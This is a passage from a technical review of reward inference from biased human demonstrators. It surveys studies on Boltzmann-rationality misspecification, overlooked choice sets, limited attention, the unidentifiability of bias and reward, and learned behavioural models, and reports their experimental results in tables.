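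| Discounting | Short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting |

They tested these biases in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw up to 30 steps of behaviour at a time and calculated the probability of each reward function. Its error was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

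A learner that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 did worse on biased demonstrators than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. Whether the learner modelled the demonstrator correctly mattered much more than which bias the demonstrator had. A wrong model also did serious harm in a driving simulation.

Log loss, however, heavily penalises giving the true reward a very low probability. Giving all 64 reward functions equal probability has a log loss of log 64 = 4.16. A learner that gave the true reward a probability of 0.9 in nine cases out of ten, but 10⁻²⁰ in the tenth, would do worse, averaging 4.7. The result therefore shows that the learner was sometimes far too confident in a wrong reward, but not how often this happened or how much someone would lose by acting on the inferred rewards.

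In many cases, the learner did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor when the demonstrator had a fixed planning horizon.

With a correct model of the demonstrator, a biased demonstrator can be more informative than a rational one. In one grid, the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational planner takes a detour around a hole to reach the larger reward in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't show what the smaller one is worth. A planner that looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, which reveals its value.

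The same thing happened in the driving simulation, where a car had to merge into traffic and there were four possible rewards. In the table, cosine similarity is 1 when the inferred reward weights are proportional to the true ones. The last column gives the normalised return from optimising the inferred reward.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
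| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The learner found out almost nothing about the reward from the driver who planned furthest ahead, because that driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. The learner's log loss was close to 1.386, the value for guessing among the four. The more short-sighted drivers revealed more about their rewards, since they went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Learning more from these drivers depends on an accurate model of their bias, which nobody has for real drivers.

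Even the assumed temperature can matter when data are scarce, although it doesn't affect the inferred ranking when the learner knows the whole policy. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in gridworlds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it underestimated the expert's reliability. Overall, underestimating β slightly was safer than overestimating it.

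If two actions differ in value by 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes the worse one 27% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 5 expects this only 0.7% of the time, so it treats a single mistake as strong evidence about the reward.

### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

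The researchers simulated such errors in four grids, where a robot had to reach a goal worth 2 and might have to cross lava. They gave the simulated person one set of possible routes and gave the robot's model of that person a different set. Regret is the return this robot lost compared with a robot whose model had the correct set, so it is negative when the robot with the wrong set got a higher return.

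| Did the person consider the best route? | Error in the robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some routes missing, others added | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. Each row has 24 cases, and one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the last row's average.

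These disastrous inferences happen when the person chooses the worst of the options the robot thinks they had. Suppose a commuter wants a short journey but knows only two routes, which take 50 and 60 minutes, and chooses the 50-minute one. A robot that thinks the options were 20, 30 and 50 minutes infers that the commuter likes long journeys, because they chose the longest. The evidence for this conclusion would be weaker if the robot also included the 60-minute route among the options.

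Freedman and her co-authors therefore suggest that designers err towards longer lists. This makes the worst case less likely but is not a complete safeguard. In the peanuts example, the robot's list is already too long, and the robot still gets the shopper's preferences backwards.

They also proved that some errors cancel on average. Suppose the person would choose the same option from either of two lists. If swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, and both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. Human oversights are unlikely to be so balanced. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean "end". The simulated person overlooked a single route that avoided the lava, and the resulting regret was 0.67.

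### Limited attention and missing information

People also overlook things while planning. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who choose which objects to keep in mind, then plan as if the others did not exist. Keeping more objects in mind leads to better plans but takes more effort. A driver may also be biased towards or against noticing a particular kind of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice.

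In one test, a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice had to reach a goal worth 100 while avoiding cones (a penalty of 10) and parked cars (a penalty of 100). Driving on ice carried no penalty itself but made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The learner was given these rewards and 100 journeys. To explain the driver's behaviour, it could add a bonus or penalty for driving on ice, and a separate one for ice between cones. It could also adjust the temperature, the discount rate and the rate of purely random choices.

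None of the candidate rewards explained the behaviour well. The real driver crossed the two icy patches between the cones about equally often. The best-fitting model crossed the first but mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

A reward with a separate value for every state and action could still match the driver's action frequencies almost exactly, as the logarithm of the policy does. But that reward would imply that the driver likes particular patches of ice, and it would probably predict badly on a road where the ice was somewhere else.

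Banerjee and colleagues inferred attention biases from the behaviour of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving from each. However, their method assumes that the reward is known, so it doesn't solve the problem of inferring the reward and the biases together.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) represents selective attention by giving each feature of the reward its own rationality value, which is zero for features the demonstrator ignores. Its simulations measure how much each feature varies across ten demonstrations when the demonstrator attends to different sets of features. A feature should vary more if the demonstrator ignores it, but also if the demonstrator notices it and doesn't care about it, so demonstrations alone may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

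Sometimes the learner lacks information. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner's features inevitably leave out things the expert cared about. Benac and colleagues, whose blood-pressure example appeared earlier, try to estimate how much is missing. They first fit one reward function to all the recorded behaviour. They then keep that reward fixed and look for the smallest extra adjustments for each episode that make the expert's actions look nearly optimal.

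They checked the method on navigation tasks where they knew what was missing. The adjustments averaged 1.2 in size when one yes-or-no fact was hidden and 2.7 when two independent facts were hidden. They then applied the method to records of clinicians treating low blood pressure in intensive care. Each hour, a clinician could give a drug, fluids, both or neither.

| Data available to the learner | Actions matched by one reward | Actions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
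|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The method fits each patient's adjustments to the same actions it is meant to explain, so the better match after adjustment is not impressive in itself. The size of the adjustments is more informative. Useful measurements reduced it by more than half, while weakly predictive ones hardly changed it.

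Even with every recorded measurement, a single reward explained fewer than two thirds of the clinicians' decisions. The gap might reflect unrecorded bedside observations, disagreements between clinicians, or mistakes. Benac and colleagues attribute it to missing information because they assume the clinicians are close to optimal.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify the bias

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a learner cannot infer both a person's reward and their behavioural model from data without further assumptions. Inferring both would otherwise be a natural way to handle people's many biases. The paper calls the behavioural model a planner and allows it to be any function from rewards to policies. The learner already knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so more observation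 would not help.

For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Someone who always takes the first of three actions may be maximising the reward (1, 0, −1), minimising the reward (−1, 0, 1), or acting from habit, whatever their reward.

One might hope to rule out the odd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Their argument has four steps:

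1. A program that describes a planner and a reward can also produce the policy, by applying one to the other. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy.
2. It takes only a little extra code to turn the policy into a pair that explains nothing. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward.
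3. Such empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged and also takes little code. So a reasonable account of what someone wants has an equally simple rival in which they want the opposite and always pursue it backwards.

The argument only works in a programming language where these operations are short, because an artificial language could make any explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the empty ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They do not prove this, but the fourth step does not depend on it.

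Watching the person in more environments doesn't help either, because the reversed explanation fits their behaviour in all of them. The learner needs a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which wants are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The standard models are assumptions of this kind, but the result leaves open whether a much weaker one would be enough.

### Learning the behavioural model

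Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions. The first is that we know the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. A neural network can then learn from those tasks how the demonstrator plans, and use what it learned to infer their rewards in other tasks. The second is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Under this assumption, the network starts as a copy of an optimal planner, and the learner adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

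The experiments used grids of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards, and six kinds of simulated demonstrator, with a noisy version of each. The learner had 8,000 policies from each demonstrator, and under the first assumption it knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner obtained when it planned with the inferred reward. The last column is for a learner that used an exact planning algorithm instead of a neural network and assumed that the demonstrator was optimal.

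| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Start near optimal | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Boltzmann | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

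Both ways of learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption. But for demonstrators without noise, an exact planner with the wrong model beat the learned planners. The neural network planned less accurately, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

Noise harmed the learners that assumed optimality far more than bias did. They treated every random move as deliberate, whereas most of the biased demonstrators still ended up at the best square, which revealed where it was. Finding that square is enough to score well here, so the test is much less strict than the log loss in *Human irrationality*. This helps to explain why the Boltzmann assumption looks reasonable in one study and disastrous in the other.

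The researchers also tried learning the planner and rewards together from a random start, with neither assumption. Planning with the inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect.

Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions. The exact planner, whose inferred rewards earned 98% of the maximum, predicted only 26%. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers the accuracy of any planner that can't predict which one the demonstrator prefers. Even so, predicting behaviour accurately did not mean that the inferred reward was accurate.

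*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does not use a planner. It trains a neural network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where both are known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method scored close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators.

They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks. Each task came with 100 demonstrations and the rewards of 10,000 sampled states. In one version, the demonstrator only gestured towards where an object should go and never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means the object reached the goal and 0 means it got no closer. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and the imitation methods scored zero or less.

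The method also worked with demonstrators that consistently reached for the wrong place, even the mirror image of the goal. Such behaviour is very far from optimal, but each goal still leads to different behaviour, so the network can learn to reverse the error. Learning this requires enough training data. When the arm circled around a wrong position in the object-moving task, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 rewards each reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.02.

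### When new demonstrators differ

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method makes the best possible use of observed behaviour, given enough data, a flexible enough network, and new demonstrators from the same population as those in the training data. A network trained only on demonstrators who reach for the mirror image of the goal can be very accurate for that group, but it will misinterpret a demonstrator who reaches for the goal itself, and may place the goal on the opposite side.

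Shah and colleagues' methods have a similar weakness, because they assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in every task. The researchers call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different rules of thumb for different activities. For example, someone who is overconfident when driving may be cautious with money.

People also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on modelling human errors assumes a person's policy stays fixed. A reward-learning method that assumes this may infer false preferences from a beginner's early mistakes. The paper studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning, using weaker assumptions than noisy optimality or always choosing what currently looks best.

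### Experiments with people

Most of these demonstrators were simulated because, as Chan, Critch and Dragan explain, an experimenter can't measure the error in an inferred reward without knowing the true one, and nobody can observe what a person really wants. Asking people doesn't solve this problem, because interpreting their answers also requires assumptions about their biases.

One way around this is to give people a task with a known reward. Schwarzer and colleagues cite several studies that did so to estimate how reliable people are or what they believe about their environment. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's human data also fitted their theory that more accurate models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards. But people may have other goals during an assigned task, such as finishing quickly, and their biases there may differ from those in everyday life.

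In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated short recordings of an agent's behaviour. They often gave different ratings to recordings with similar returns under the task's own reward, which the simulated raters did not do. The researchers suggest that people were expressing preferences that the task's reward leaves out, but inconsistent rating could produce much the same pattern.
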